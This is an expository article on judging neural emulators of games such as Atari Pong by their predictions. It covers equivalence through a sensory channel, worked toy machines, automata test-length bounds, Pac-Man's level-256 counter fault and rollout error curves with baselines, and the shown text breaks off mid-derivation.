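# Judging a learned world model by its predictions: when a neural emulator matches the original environment as seen through a sensory channel

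## An environment, its screen and a network that imitates it

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse or a stretch of road, will respond to actions. Researchers use the term loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. A neural emulator is a world model that outputs observations, such as the images on a game screen, and can run in place of the environment it learned from. When a player presses a key, for example, a neural network computes the next image without running the game's own program.

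When a network produces correct images of a game, people may conclude that it has understood the game. In *Learning to track environment state via predictive autoencoding*, Andrecki and Taylor (2021) accepted part of that conclusion and rejected another part, using Atari 2600 games as their example. Their argument is based on a simple description of a world and an observer.

### States, observations and actions

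At each time step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which contains everything that bears on what happens next. A transition function $T$ turns each state into the one that follows:

$$s_t = T(s_{t-1})$$

The observer has no access to the state. It receives an observation $o_t$, which a second function $P$ computes from the state:

$$o_t = P(s_t)$$

Andrecki and Taylor call the observation a projection because $P$ usually drops much of the state's information, as a shadow keeps an object's outline but loses its depth. Two different states can therefore produce the same observation. But an observer can still learn how the world tends to change by combining many observations over time.

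The sensory channel is the route by which observations arrive. For a video game, it is normally the sequence of screen images, and each observation is one image, or frame. The hidden state is the whole state $s_t$ behind the images, including anything the screen displays. In a tennis game, for example, the ball's position is part of the hidden state even though it is visible on the screen.

The observer in this picture is passive. It watches and never intervenes, which suits a person looking at traffic but not a person playing a game. Andrecki and Taylor remark that one could extend the picture by giving the observer control over a fraction of the world's state. The usual way to write this adds an action $a$ to the transition function:

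$$s_t = T(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = P(s_t)$$

The player's policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history of observations and actions so far, $o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t$. If chance plays a role, $T$ and $P$ give probabilities instead of single outcomes.

In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) match each of these symbols to a part of the shooting game DOOM. The state is the contents of the program's working memory, and the actions are key presses. $P$ is the rendering code, which draws the screen, and $T$ is the rest of the program's logic.

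### The Atari 2600 as an environment

The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, is small enough to describe almost completely, using figures from *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). A cartridge holds the game's program, which is typically 2 to 4 kilobytes, and the console has 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, has a palette of 128 colours and updates 60 times a second. The joystick has three positions on each of its two axes and a single button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions.

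Those 128 bytes are nearly all of the hidden state. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) also include registers and timers in the state, and note that the console has no separate memory for the picture, so the state alone determines every frame. Some games, including Pong and Breakout, use a rotating paddle controller instead of the joystick. For these, a complete description of the state must also include the controller's current position, according to *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021).

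Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, went through annotated source code for 22 games to find out what the bytes mean. The bytes store such things as the locations of moving figures, the state of a clock and the number of the room the player is in. For Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the researchers labelled six quantities: the positions of the player's and opponent's paddles, the ball's two coordinates and the two scores. A viewer can read all six off the screen. The list doesn't include the ball's direction of travel, which the game must also keep in some form because the ball's next position depends on it.

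An Atari frame is much larger than the game's state, whereas Andrecki and Taylor generally expect an observation to have far fewer dimensions than the state. The frame has 33,600 pixels at 7 bits each, about 230 times as many bits as the memory that holds the state. Most of those bits encode background and repeated shapes, which the program supplies. The frame can still leave out part of the state, such as the bit that records whether a ball is moving left or right.

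Researchers run these games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software introduced by Bellemare and colleagues. It accepts an action, advances the game and returns a frame and the score. It can also save and restore the complete state of a game, so an experimenter can return to the same moment and try a different action. The software is still under development, and the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) list a new version in May 2026.

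The sensory channel is a setting in this software. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists three kinds of observation: the colour image a human player would see, a greyscale version, or the 128 bytes of memory. An observer who receives the bytes has almost nothing left to infer. A claim that two systems match therefore needs to name the channel, which for Atari is nearly always the screen.

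### Two kinds of emulator

Almost all of this research uses software in place of a real console. ALE is built on Stella, an open-source program that imitates the Atari 2600's hardware. Stella reads the cartridge's code and carries out each instruction as the console's processor would, updating its own copy of the 128 bytes of memory and drawing the resulting frame. The "original environment" in an Atari experiment is therefore already a very faithful imitation of a machine.

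A software emulator of this sort runs the game's original program. Valevski and colleagues note that enthusiasts have run DOOM on kitchen appliances and a treadmill, and that in every case the hardware still executes the program people wrote by hand. Stella likewise runs the original program for Pong. It reproduces the processor rather than any particular game, so it can load hundreds of different cartridges.

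A neural emulator is trained on recorded play, which consists of frames and the actions that accompanied them. The network receives some past frames and an action and predicts the next frame. A training procedure compares the prediction with the true frame and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this over a great many examples. The network never receives the game's program or the contents of memory.

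In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to mimic the Atari software emulator. They call the emulator *env* and the network *env'*. Both accept the same actions and return images in the same format, so an agent that can play in one can play in the other without modification. A judge can therefore send the same actions to both and directly compare the images they return.

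### Past frames and memory

A single Pong frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A ball moving left and a ball moving right can produce the same frame, but the next frame will differ. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), a paper on agents that play from the screen, calls such states perceptually aliased. Many Atari games also flicker, drawing an object only on alternate frames, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, so an object that exists in the game may be missing from a given frame.

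A network that predicts the next frame therefore needs some access to the past. The simpler method is to supply several frames at once. Kaiser and colleagues stack the last four, and the change in the ball's position between frames shows its direction and speed. Valevski and colleagues supply 64 frames of DOOM, a little over three seconds of play. A fixed window has a drawback, which Po, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *MultiGen* for games that players explore on foot. Once the frames showing a corridor have left the window, the network has to reinvent the corridor from incomplete evidence.

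The alternative is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, built the network that Andrecki and Taylor cite, and it works this way. Writing $m_t$ for the memory, one step looks like this:

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, C(o_{t-1})), \qquad \hat{o}_t = D(m_t)$$

The function $C$ compresses the latest frame into a shorter list of numbers. The function $f$ combines that list with the latest action and the old memory to produce a new memory, and $D$ expands the new memory into a predicted frame $\hat{o}_t$. Training sets all three functions. The numbers in $m_t$ are a latent representation, the network's own encoding of what it has received so far. Training does not require them to resemble the game's 128 bytes.

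Memory of this kind can recover information that single frames lack. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), a recurrent agent played a flickering version of Pong and received one frame at a time, yet individual units in its memory layer responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. It is hard to guess from a game's appearance how much of the past a network needs. Bellemare and colleagues found through a simple experiment that fully predicting the player's paddle in Atari Pong requires knowing the last 18 actions.

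### One step and many steps

One of the two ways a trained network can make predictions is one-step prediction, in which it always receives true past frames. It predicts frame 101 from the real frames up to 100, then frame 102 from the real frames up to 101, so a mistake in one prediction never affects the next.

In a rollout, the network receives its own earlier outputs as input. It usually starts from a short run of real frames, ten in the experiments of Chiappa and colleagues, and then uses each predicted frame as input for the next step. The actions still come from outside the network. Errors can build up, because a ball drawn slightly too high in one frame becomes the starting point for the next. The number of steps in a rollout is its horizon.

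Anyone who plays inside a neural emulator is playing in a rollout, because no true frames exist for the game they are creating. A network can do well at one-step prediction and still be useless as a replacement for the original game.

### What Andrecki and Taylor claim

Andrecki and Taylor hold that one can test an agent's understanding of its environment by how accurately it predicts future observations. They give the example of the network of Chiappa and colleagues, which they say reliably predicted Atari observations tens of time steps ahead.

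From this success they conclude only that the original environment and the learned emulator are difficult to tell apart through a specific sensory channel, the game screens that both systems output. They call the two "largely functionally equivalent" for a judge with only that channel. In their view, the success does not mean that the network reconstructed the machine code that implements Atari emulation, or that it represents the game in a way similar to the one the game's developers chose.

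In that phrase, "functionally" limits the claim to the systems' outputs, whatever happens inside them. "Largely" means that some differences remain, but leaves their number and kind unspecified. Strict equivalence would require the same observations, or the same probabilities of observations, for every possible sequence of actions. The judge also sees only the screens, and a judge who could read the console's memory might immediately reach a different verdict.

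The passage is also an illustration rather than a finding. It comes from the background part of a paper about a different network, which Andrecki and Taylor tested on 28-by-28-pixel images of simulated moving balls. They ran no Atari experiment and did not ask a judge to compare two screens. Support for their example has to come from the work of Chiappa and colleagues and from later neural emulators.

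### Why Atari is the easy case

Andrecki and Taylor warn that Atari is in many ways "the easiest case" of the prediction problem, because the system is almost fully observable and deterministic.

An environment is fully observable when a single observation contains all the information in the state, as a view of the board roughly does in chess. Atari games are not fully observable, as the example of the Pong ball shows, and Giacobbe and Kroening prefer to treat them as partially observable. Still, "almost" fully observable is a fair description of a game like Pong, because a few consecutive frames supply most of the information that a single frame lacks.

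A deterministic environment always produces the same next state from the same state and action. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the console had no source of randomness, and that in ALE's original form a given sequence of actions from the start of a game always leads to the same outcome. Events that look random to a player often depend on the exact timing of the player's button presses. Determinism makes prediction much simpler, because a predictor can compute one future instead of keeping track of many possible ones. Andrecki and Taylor note that in a world with real chance events, a network of the usual type tends to output an average of the possible futures, which appears on screen as a blur.

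Experimenters can make the environment harder to predict. Machado and colleagues worried that agents were scoring well by memorising a fixed series of actions and ignoring the screen, so they introduced "sticky actions", where at each step the environment has a set probability of repeating the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. The default probability is now 25 per cent, which the Farama Foundation describes as the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect any lag. The game's rules are still deterministic, but the same state and chosen action can lead to two different frames, so an emulator of the whole set-up has to get the probabilities right.

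Even without sticky actions, a network could not store every possible game. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that 18 actions at 60 frames a second allow about $10^{75}$ sequences in one second of play. Recorded games cover only a tiny fraction of these, so the network has to produce frames for action sequences that were not in its training data.

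## What it means to be equivalent through a sensory channel

Two systems are functionally equivalent through a sensory channel if no sequence of actions can reveal a difference between them. Write $E$ for the original environment and $M$ for the emulator. For every number of steps $T$, every sequence of actions and every sequence of observations, the two must give the same probability:

$$P_E(o_0, \dots, o_T \mid a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}) = P_M(o_0, \dots, o_T \mid a_0, \dots, a_{T-1})$$

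In a deterministic game, the equation requires identical frames. Researchers who test software against a specification call this property behavioural equivalence. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a strong property because it requires equal outputs on infinitely many inputs.

The definition fixes the actions in advance, whereas a real judge watches the screen and decides what to try next. This gives the judge no extra power. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, meaning all the observations and actions so far, and let $\pi$ be the judge's policy. The probability of a complete transcript is

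$$P(o_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The factors containing $\pi$ depend only on the judge, so they are the same whichever system is running. The other factors depend on the system, and they are equal if the two systems are equivalent. So if no fixed action sequence reveals a difference, a judge who chooses actions based on what the screen shows won't find one either.

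### A bouncing ball, built four ways

A small game illustrates the definition. A ball moves along a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, one cell per time step, and bounces back at each end. The screen shows only which cell the ball is in. At each step, the player can either wait or press a button that reverses the ball.

Machine A is the original environment. Its memory holds the ball's cell and direction. At each step it flips the direction if the player has pressed the button, turns the ball round if it is facing a wall, and then moves it one cell.

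Machine B stores a single number, a phase $k$ from 0 to 5, and no direction. At each step B adds 1 to the phase, going from 5 back to 0, and looks up the cell to display in the table 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. If the player has pressed the button, B first changes $k$ to $-k$ modulo 6, which swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4 and leaves 0 and 3 unchanged.

| Phase in B | Memory of A | Cell on screen | Next cell after waiting | Next cell after pressing |
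|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 0, either direction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | cell 1, moving right | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | cell 2, moving right | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | cell 3, either direction | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | cell 2, moving left | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | cell 1, moving left | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the ball is in cell 1, moving right, and the player presses the button. A flips the direction and moves the ball to cell 0. B changes its phase from 1 to 5, adds 1, wraps round to 0 and displays cell 0. The other rows work the same way. If A and B start a step in the same row, either action takes both to the same new row, so they display the same cell forever, whatever the player does. This short check covers infinitely many action sequences, but it requires looking inside both machines.

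Machine C is machine B with a counter added. The ball moves normally for 600 steps, or ten seconds at 60 steps a second, and then stops permanently.

Machine D is B without the button rule. Its phase goes up by 1 at every step, whether or not the player presses the button.

### What the verdict depends on

"Is this emulator equivalent to the game?" has no answer until somebody specifies the channel, the permitted actions, the horizon and the starting states.

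A judge who could read the machines' memory would immediately tell A from B, because one stores a cell and a direction and the other a single number. A poorer channel can hide differences that the screen shows. If the screen were replaced by a lamp that lights up when the ball is in cell 0, a version of B with the table 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 would match A perfectly, even though it puts the ball in cells that do not exist in the original. In general, a match through one channel carries over to any channel computable from it. For example, two games that match in colour also match in greyscale, though the converse need not hold.

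Whether Machine D counts as equivalent to A depends on which actions the judge may take. A judge who only watches will never distinguish D from A. A judge who presses the button only while the ball is at either end will also fail, because those presses have no effect in the original. But one press while the ball is in cell 1 or 2 reveals the difference in the next frame. This matters for the claim about Atari because Andrecki and Taylor describe a passive observer. D would pass any test of understanding based only on that observer's predictions, even though it would be useless to a player.

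Machine C shows the effect of the horizon. It matches A in every test of 600 steps or fewer. Any longer test reveals the fault, whatever the judge presses, because the ball in A never stays in the same cell for two consecutive steps.

The definition compares two systems, each starting in a particular state. If A starts in cell 1 moving right and B starts at phase 5, both display cell 1, but next A displays cell 2 and B displays cell 0. The short run of real frames at the start of a rollout normally puts the two systems in matching states. Two frames are enough for B because they show where the ball is and which way it is moving. Ordinary frames, however many there are, don't show the value of C's counter, but a judge who could start C with the counter at 590 would find the fault in 11 steps.

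Testing from a single starting state is also weak because a recording of one game passes if the original is deterministic and the judge always plays the same actions. Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to counter the same weakness in tests of game-playing agents. Adding a few more starting states doesn't remove the problem. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that having 30 possible starting states makes memorisation harder for agents, but still possible.

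Much of machine learning requires only a small average error under one policy, which is a weaker standard than equivalence. An experimenter records games played by some agent, uses the emulator to predict each next frame and averages the errors. Suppose the agent in the bouncing-ball game presses the button at random on 1 per cent of steps. D's rule for the next frame is wrong only when a press comes while the ball is in cell 1 or 2, where it spends two thirds of its time. D is therefore right on about 99.3 per cent of steps if the experimenter corrects its phase before every prediction. In a rollout, where nobody corrects the phase, the first press in cell 1 or 2 puts D out of step with A. D then displays the wrong cell in two thirds of the frames until another press changes the pattern.

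### Why observations do not settle the mechanism

In 1956 Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine only by supplying inputs and recording outputs. He called such experiments *gedanken-experiments*, or thought experiments. According to *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024), he was not trying to design practical tests. Such experiments can at best identify a machine up to equivalence. If machines A and B are equivalent, every experiment has the same result on both, so the experimenter cannot tell which one is being tested.

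Outputs determine a system's states if states are defined using the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when any further sequence of actions would produce the same observations after both. A state defined this way records everything about the past that makes a difference to future observations, and nothing else.

Machine A can hold eight memory contents, four cells times two directions. Cell 0 facing left and cell 0 facing right always lead to the same future, because the ball has to move right in either case. The same is true of the two at cell 3. That leaves six classes, one for each phase of B. Phases 1 and 5 display the same cell, but they are different states, because the next cell is 2 after phase 1 and 0 after phase 5.

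In that example, one more step separates the two states, but other pairs may need many. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that checking only the next output is unreliable when the shortest sequence that separates two states is longer than one step, and they build measurements on this idea.

The classes limit how different two equivalent machines can be. Any machine that matches A must have at least six distinct memory contents, since a machine that had the same contents in phases 1 and 5 would give the same next frame in both. Someone who knew how the machine worked could therefore always recover the class from its memory. The observations don't determine how the machine encodes the class, what else it stores or how it calculates the next step, so for real neural emulators these questions have to be answered empirically.

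In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh turned this view of state into a way of building models. They describe an environment entirely by the probabilities of observations given actions, as in the definition of equivalence above. They define a test as a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations, and its prediction as the probability of seeing those observations if one takes those actions. Someone who knew the result of every possible test would know everything about the system. A predictive state representation is a short list of tests whose current predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for any other test.

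The last two columns of the table above contain an example. They answer two questions: which cell comes next if the player waits, and which comes next if the player presses? The six rows give six different pairs of answers. A machine could store only the current pair, update it after each action and match A and B forever, without containing a direction or a phase. (Each answer combines several tests in Littman and colleagues' sense, one for each cell that might appear.)

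Their own example, which includes chance, is a system with five hidden states in a row. An action called *float* moves it one place left or right at random, and an action called *reset* sends it to the far right. The observation is 1 if the system is reset when it is already at the far right, and 0 otherwise. Straight after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A model with a fixed window of past steps can't reproduce this exactly, because once the last reset has left the window, the model has no record of how many floats have followed it.

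Littman and colleagues proved that if an environment can be described with $n$ hidden states, then at most $n$ tests are enough, each no longer than $n$ steps. In this version, each prediction is a weighted sum of the stored ones. For the float and reset system, their procedure finds five tests, but two are enough if the rule for updating the predictions can be more complicated. So an emulator could match an environment that has hidden states using only forecasts about the screen, without copying the states. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) similarly treats systems that hold beliefs as equivalent if their beliefs change in the same way, however each system implements them.

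### How long a test would have to be

A judge who can't look inside the machines can still know exactly when to stop testing if both are deterministic and their numbers of states, $n$ and $n'$, are known. If the machines ever differ, some sequence of actions reveals the difference within $n + n' - 1$ observations, counting the one before the first action.

To see why, suppose we group all $n + n'$ states by what they display now. We then split any group whose members lead to different groups under the same action, and repeat until a round splits nothing, since no later round would split anything either. Each round accounts for one more action. If every state displays the same thing, no group ever splits. Otherwise, we start with at least two groups and end with at most $n + n'$. Each round of splitting adds at least one group, so there are at most $n + n' - 2$ such rounds. Two states still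 in the same group at the end will never produce different observations under the same actions.

The limit is still $n + n' - 1$ when the machines behave randomly. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) credits Paz (1971) with this result for hidden Markov models, which produce outputs at random from hidden states. *On the Theory of Stochastic Automata* (2021) gives the same limit for random machines that also accept inputs. It also constructs an $n$-state machine with two states that look identical in every test of up to $n - 2$ steps but differ at step $n - 1$.

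Machine B has 6 possible memory contents, and Machine C has 3,606 (6 phases times 601 counter values). Any difference between them must therefore be visible within the limit of 3,611 observations, and it appears in the 602nd.

But the limit depends on knowing the number of states. Without that knowledge, no finite set of tests is enough. As Vaandrager and Melse explain, if the longest test has $N$ inputs, a machine can pass every test and still behave wrongly after $N$ inputs. C is such a machine for any set of tests that stops at 600 steps.

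A judge who knows the number of states must still find the right sequence of actions. This is easy for C, because every long sequence exposes it. It would be harder for a version of B that freezes only after one particular series of 20 waits and presses. Such a system resembles a combination lock, an example Vaandrager and Melse trace to Moore. There are 2^20, or about a million, series of that length, and a judge who doesn't know the combination may have to try nearly all of them.

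The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently, is a standard way to build a set of tests that will find any fault in a machine of limited size. It requires a complete description of the original. The engineer chooses one set of action sequences that reaches every state of the original and a second set that tells those states apart. Each test consists of a sequence from the first set, then up to $k + 1$ arbitrary actions, then a sequence from the second set. Kocsis and colleagues state that if a machine has at most $k$ more states than the original and passes every test, it is equivalent to the original. They also extend the method to machines that can move to several states at once and to machines whose transitions carry numerical weights.

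For the bouncing ball, six sequences reach the six phases. The judge can distinguish the phases with two sequences, doing nothing and waiting one step. If the emulator has no more states than the original, the method gives at most 36 tests, none longer than six actions. Allowing for ten extra states raises this to about 49,000 tests, and allowing for twenty raises it to about 50 million. The judge would need about $10^{1085}$ tests to be certain of catching every faulty emulator as large as C, although 601 waits would catch C itself.

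Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume that a closed system has only a few extra states, since each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that a tester can reach every state of the emulator by going to a familiar state and then taking a few arbitrary actions. This assumption allows for far more extra states, and they show that some existing methods, including the W-method, already find every fault under it. It suits faults close to normal play, but it does not cover C, whose frozen states are 600 steps from the start.

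None of these methods is remotely practical for Atari games. The console's 128 bytes of memory have $2^{1024}$ possible states, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. Many never occur in a real game, but nobody has counted those that do. At 60 frames a second, a test that ran to the limit would take about $10^{299}$ years. The emulator's states also count towards the limit, and a recurrent network with a memory of only 100 32-bit numbers has $2^{3200}$ possible states.

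Trying every short sequence is hardly better. With 18 actions, ten steps, or a sixth of a second of play, allow $18^{10}$ sequences, about $3.6 \times 10^{12}$. Bellemare and colleagues reported that their software could run up to 6,000 frames a second. At that speed, playing every sequence from one starting state would take about 190 years, or about 20 if the game were saved at each branching point. Bellemare and colleagues note that few games respond differently to all 18 actions at every step, but even three distinct actions allow about $4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences in one second of play.

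A finite set of tests can prove that an emulator differs from an Atari game, but passing them all does not prove that the two are equivalent. To conclude that they are, the judge must also assume something about which faults are likely.

### A real counter in Pac-Man

The 1980 arcade game Pac-Man contains a fault much like the one in Machine C. *The Pac-Man Dossier* (Pittman, 2015) describes the fault using the game's disassembled code. Namco's developers meant the game to have no ending. Players found that every level after the 21st was identical, and most concluded that the game went on forever. Eventually a few skilled players finished 255 levels in a row, which took several hours, and reached a broken screen at level 256 that even the developers had not known about.

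The cause is a counter stored in a single byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255. The game numbers its levels from 0, so at level 256 the counter is 255. The routine that draws a row of fruit and other symbols at the bottom of the screen copies this value and adds 1. The result doesn't fit in a byte and becomes 0. The routine then draws a symbol, subtracts 1 and checks whether the value has reached 0. Since the value starts at 0, the first subtraction changes it to 255, and the routine draws 256 symbols before it stops.

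The extra symbols cover part of the maze. *dot two* (2021), another account of the fault, describes the left side of the board as normal and slightly more than half the screen as garbage. Unlike the ball in Machine C, Pac-Man can still move. But according to *Pac-Man Has Parallel Universes*, the maze no longer has enough dots to complete the level, even if the player loses every life on purpose to make some of them reappear.

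The row of symbols covers the current level and the six before it, and every level from the 13th on uses the same key symbol. From level 19 onwards the row therefore always shows seven keys, so it provides no warning as the hidden counter continues to rise.

Here the original has the counter and a neural emulator would probably lack it. A network trained on recordings of levels 1 to 100 would have no evidence of the fault. If it had learned those levels perfectly, it would most likely draw an intact maze at level 256, and so would not be equivalent to Pac-Man, which draws a broken one. Choosing the starting state makes the test much shorter. Some versions of the game have what Pittman calls a "rack test" switch, which lets a machine's owner skip to the next level, so a tester could reach the broken screen without playing for hours.

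### Nearly equivalent

Exact equivalence is too strict for most learned models. Wolfe, James and Singh began developing an approximate theory in *Approximate Predictive State Representations* (2008) because attempts to learn exact predictive models could not scale to complex systems. Andrecki and Taylor's word "largely" also requires an approximate standard, with a stated limit on how much difference is allowed.

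Total variation distance is a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event, such as "the ball is in cell 2 or 3". The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common.

Suppose the two systems start with the same observation. After every history that both can produce, and for every permitted action, suppose also that their probabilities for the next observation are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Now imagine running them side by side, with chance events matched up as closely as possible. As long as the two transcripts agree, the probability that they part at the next step is at most $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ steps, the distance between the probabilities of whole transcripts is therefore at most

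$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon$$

A judge sees one transcript and has to say which of two systems produced it, knowing that each was equally likely. Guessing is right half the time. The best possible strategy is right $(1 + d)/2$ of the time, where $d$ is the distance between the two systems' transcript distributions. Since $d$ is at most $T\varepsilon$, the judge is right at most $(1 + T\varepsilon)/2$ of the time, which is 55 per cent when $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$.

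A version of B with an occasional fault comes close to this limit. At each step, its ball has a probability of 0.001 of staying where it is. The judge's best strategy is to answer "emulator" if the ball sticks and "original" otherwise. This strategy is always right for the original and right 9.5 per cent of the time for the emulator, which is the probability of at least one fault in 100 steps. Its average accuracy is 54.8 per cent.

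At Atari's frame rate, though, 100 steps last less than two seconds. With the same $\varepsilon$, the simple limit reaches 100 per cent at 1,000 steps and so guarantees nothing, while the more exact formula gives about 82 per cent. Keeping the judge to 55 per cent over a full minute would require an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.00003. The limit depends on the total number of steps across all transcripts, so it is the same for ten games of 100 steps as for one game of 1,000.

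Total variation is also very strict about pictures. If the game and the emulator are both deterministic, the distance at each step is either 0 or 1, and a single pixel in a slightly wrong shade makes it 1. A person probably wouldn't notice that difference, though a computer comparing the frames would detect it. The same mathematics applies to a coarser channel that carries only what a person can see, but defining that channel requires someone to specify what a person can see.

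The guarantee requires a small difference after every history, and a small average doesn't provide that. If the experimenter measures total variation along games in the original, $T$ times the average distance is a valid limit for a judge who plays by the same policy from the same starting states over the same number of steps. The limit doesn't cover a judge who plays differently. Suppose an agent presses the button on 1 per cent of steps. The average distance between D and A is then about 0.0067, which is low only because the agent rarely presses the button, the one action that D gets wrong. Over two steps, this limits a judge who plays as the agent does to about 51 per cent accuracy, but a judge who starts with the ball in cell 0, waits once and then presses the button will identify D every time.

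Most experimenters don't measure total variation either. They often average the squared differences between the pixels of the predicted and true frames, a measure Andrecki and Taylor call "often uninformative". If a ball covers 8 of an Atari screen's 33,600 pixels, an emulator that leaves it out still gets 99.98 per cent of the pixels right.

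## How to run the emulator forward and score its predictions

An Atari game has too many possible action sequences to test them all, so experimenters usually test an emulator on a sample of recorded play. They give it the actions from each recording and compare the frames it predicts with the ones the game produced.

### The rollout test

The experimenter first holds some recorded games out of training. This takes extra care with a deterministic game, because two recordings that start at the same point and contain the same actions are identical. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, tested predictions for Pong and Space Invaders on 100 recordings of ten steps each. They played random actions before each recording to vary the starting point, and made sure that no test recording exactly matched one in the training set. Held-out games also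 easily expose memorisation. Andrecki and Taylor found that their network tended to memorise the paths of individual balls when the training set was small.

The emulator next warms up on true frames from the start of a held-out game. Andrecki and Taylor use eight frames. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, use only one for videos of robot arms, but one frame would be too few for Pong. Warm-up frames don't count towards the score. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compares models that need four to nine warm-up frames and scores each on 32 predicted frames.

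After the warm-up, the emulator runs on its own outputs, but the actions have to come from the recording. If a player chose new actions in response to the emulator's frames, the game would diverge from the recording, and we would have no true frames to compare with the emulator's.

The experimenter then calculates the error separately for each step $h$, averaged over the $N$ recordings:

$$E(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(\hat{o}^{(i)}_h,\, o^{(i)}_h\big)$$

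Here $o^{(i)}_h$ is the true frame at step $h$ of recording $i$, $\hat{o}^{(i)}_h$ is the predicted frame, and $d$ is any measure of the difference between two frames. A plot of $E(h)$ against $h$ shows when and how badly the predictions fail. A single average over all steps would not distinguish an emulator that is slightly wrong throughout from one that is perfect for 50 steps and then loses the ball.

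One-step tests often make a poor emulator look good, because each prediction starts from a true frame instead of the emulator's previous prediction. Kipf and colleagues compared several models of three bodies moving under gravity, measuring how often a model's prediction was closer to the true state than to any of a set of alternatives. Their own model and two simpler ones all scored 100 per cent at one step, but 75.5, 67.9 and 23.6 per cent at ten. *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021) reports a similar fall for a model of Pong, from 96.6 per cent at one step to 76.7 at five and 52.8 at ten.

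### Baselines

An error curve is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline repeats the last true frame for the whole rollout. This can be hard to beat because most of a game screen stays the same from one moment to the next.

Maheshwari (2026), in *Prediction or Persistence?*, measured how much of a model's score such copying can explain. Each model received a clip of household activity, filmed from the point of view of the person doing it, and had to pick the true continuation from 11 candidates taken from the same video. Guessing succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time. One version of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time. With its predictor switched off, so that it chose the candidate most like the clip it had received, it still succeeded 39.6 per cent of the time. When the continuation lasted only one second, it did better without the predictor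 (50.0 per cent) than with it (45.2 per cent). The later V-JEPA 2.1 scored 73.6 per cent with its predictor and 44.4 per cent without, so its predictor helped substantially. These models predict internal representations instead of frames, but the same comparison works for an emulator.

Another baseline ignores the actions. An experimenter can train a second network without them or, without retraining, give the emulator actions from the wrong recordings. If the error barely changes, the emulator isn't using the actions. In one of Scardecchia and Yang's experiments, shuffling the actions roughly doubled the pixel error. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that hiding or shuffling the actions raised the one-step error in every case tested. Such a rise shows that a model uses the actions, but the model may still respond to them incorrectly.

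*AnyGoal* (2026) explains how a network can learn to ignore actions. Suppose all the recordings come from one player, who always moves the paddle towards the ball. The network can then predict the paddle's movement from the ball's position without using the actions. It would score well on held-out games by the same player but make wrong predictions for anyone who moved the paddle differently. An experimenter can check for this directly with the Arcade Learning Environment's save function, by returning to a saved moment, choosing an action the recorded player would not have chosen, and comparing the emulator's prediction with what the game does. If only the emulator's videos are available, an experimenter can try to infer the actions from the motion on the screen, as *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) does, and compare them with the actions the emulator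 received.

Many emulators compress each frame into a short code, predict the next code and expand it into an image. Compressing and expanding a true frame, with no prediction, shows how much of the error comes from compression. Scardecchia and Yang use this as a reference.

### How errors grow

Let $e_t$ be the distance between the emulator's state and the true state after $t$ steps, such as the number of pixels between the predicted ball and the real one. Suppose that the emulator makes a new error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, even when it starts from the correct state. Suppose also that one step can multiply the distance between two states by at most $L$, a number called the Lipschitz constant. Then

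$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon$$

If the rollout starts with no error, repeating this $n$ times gives

$$e_n \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

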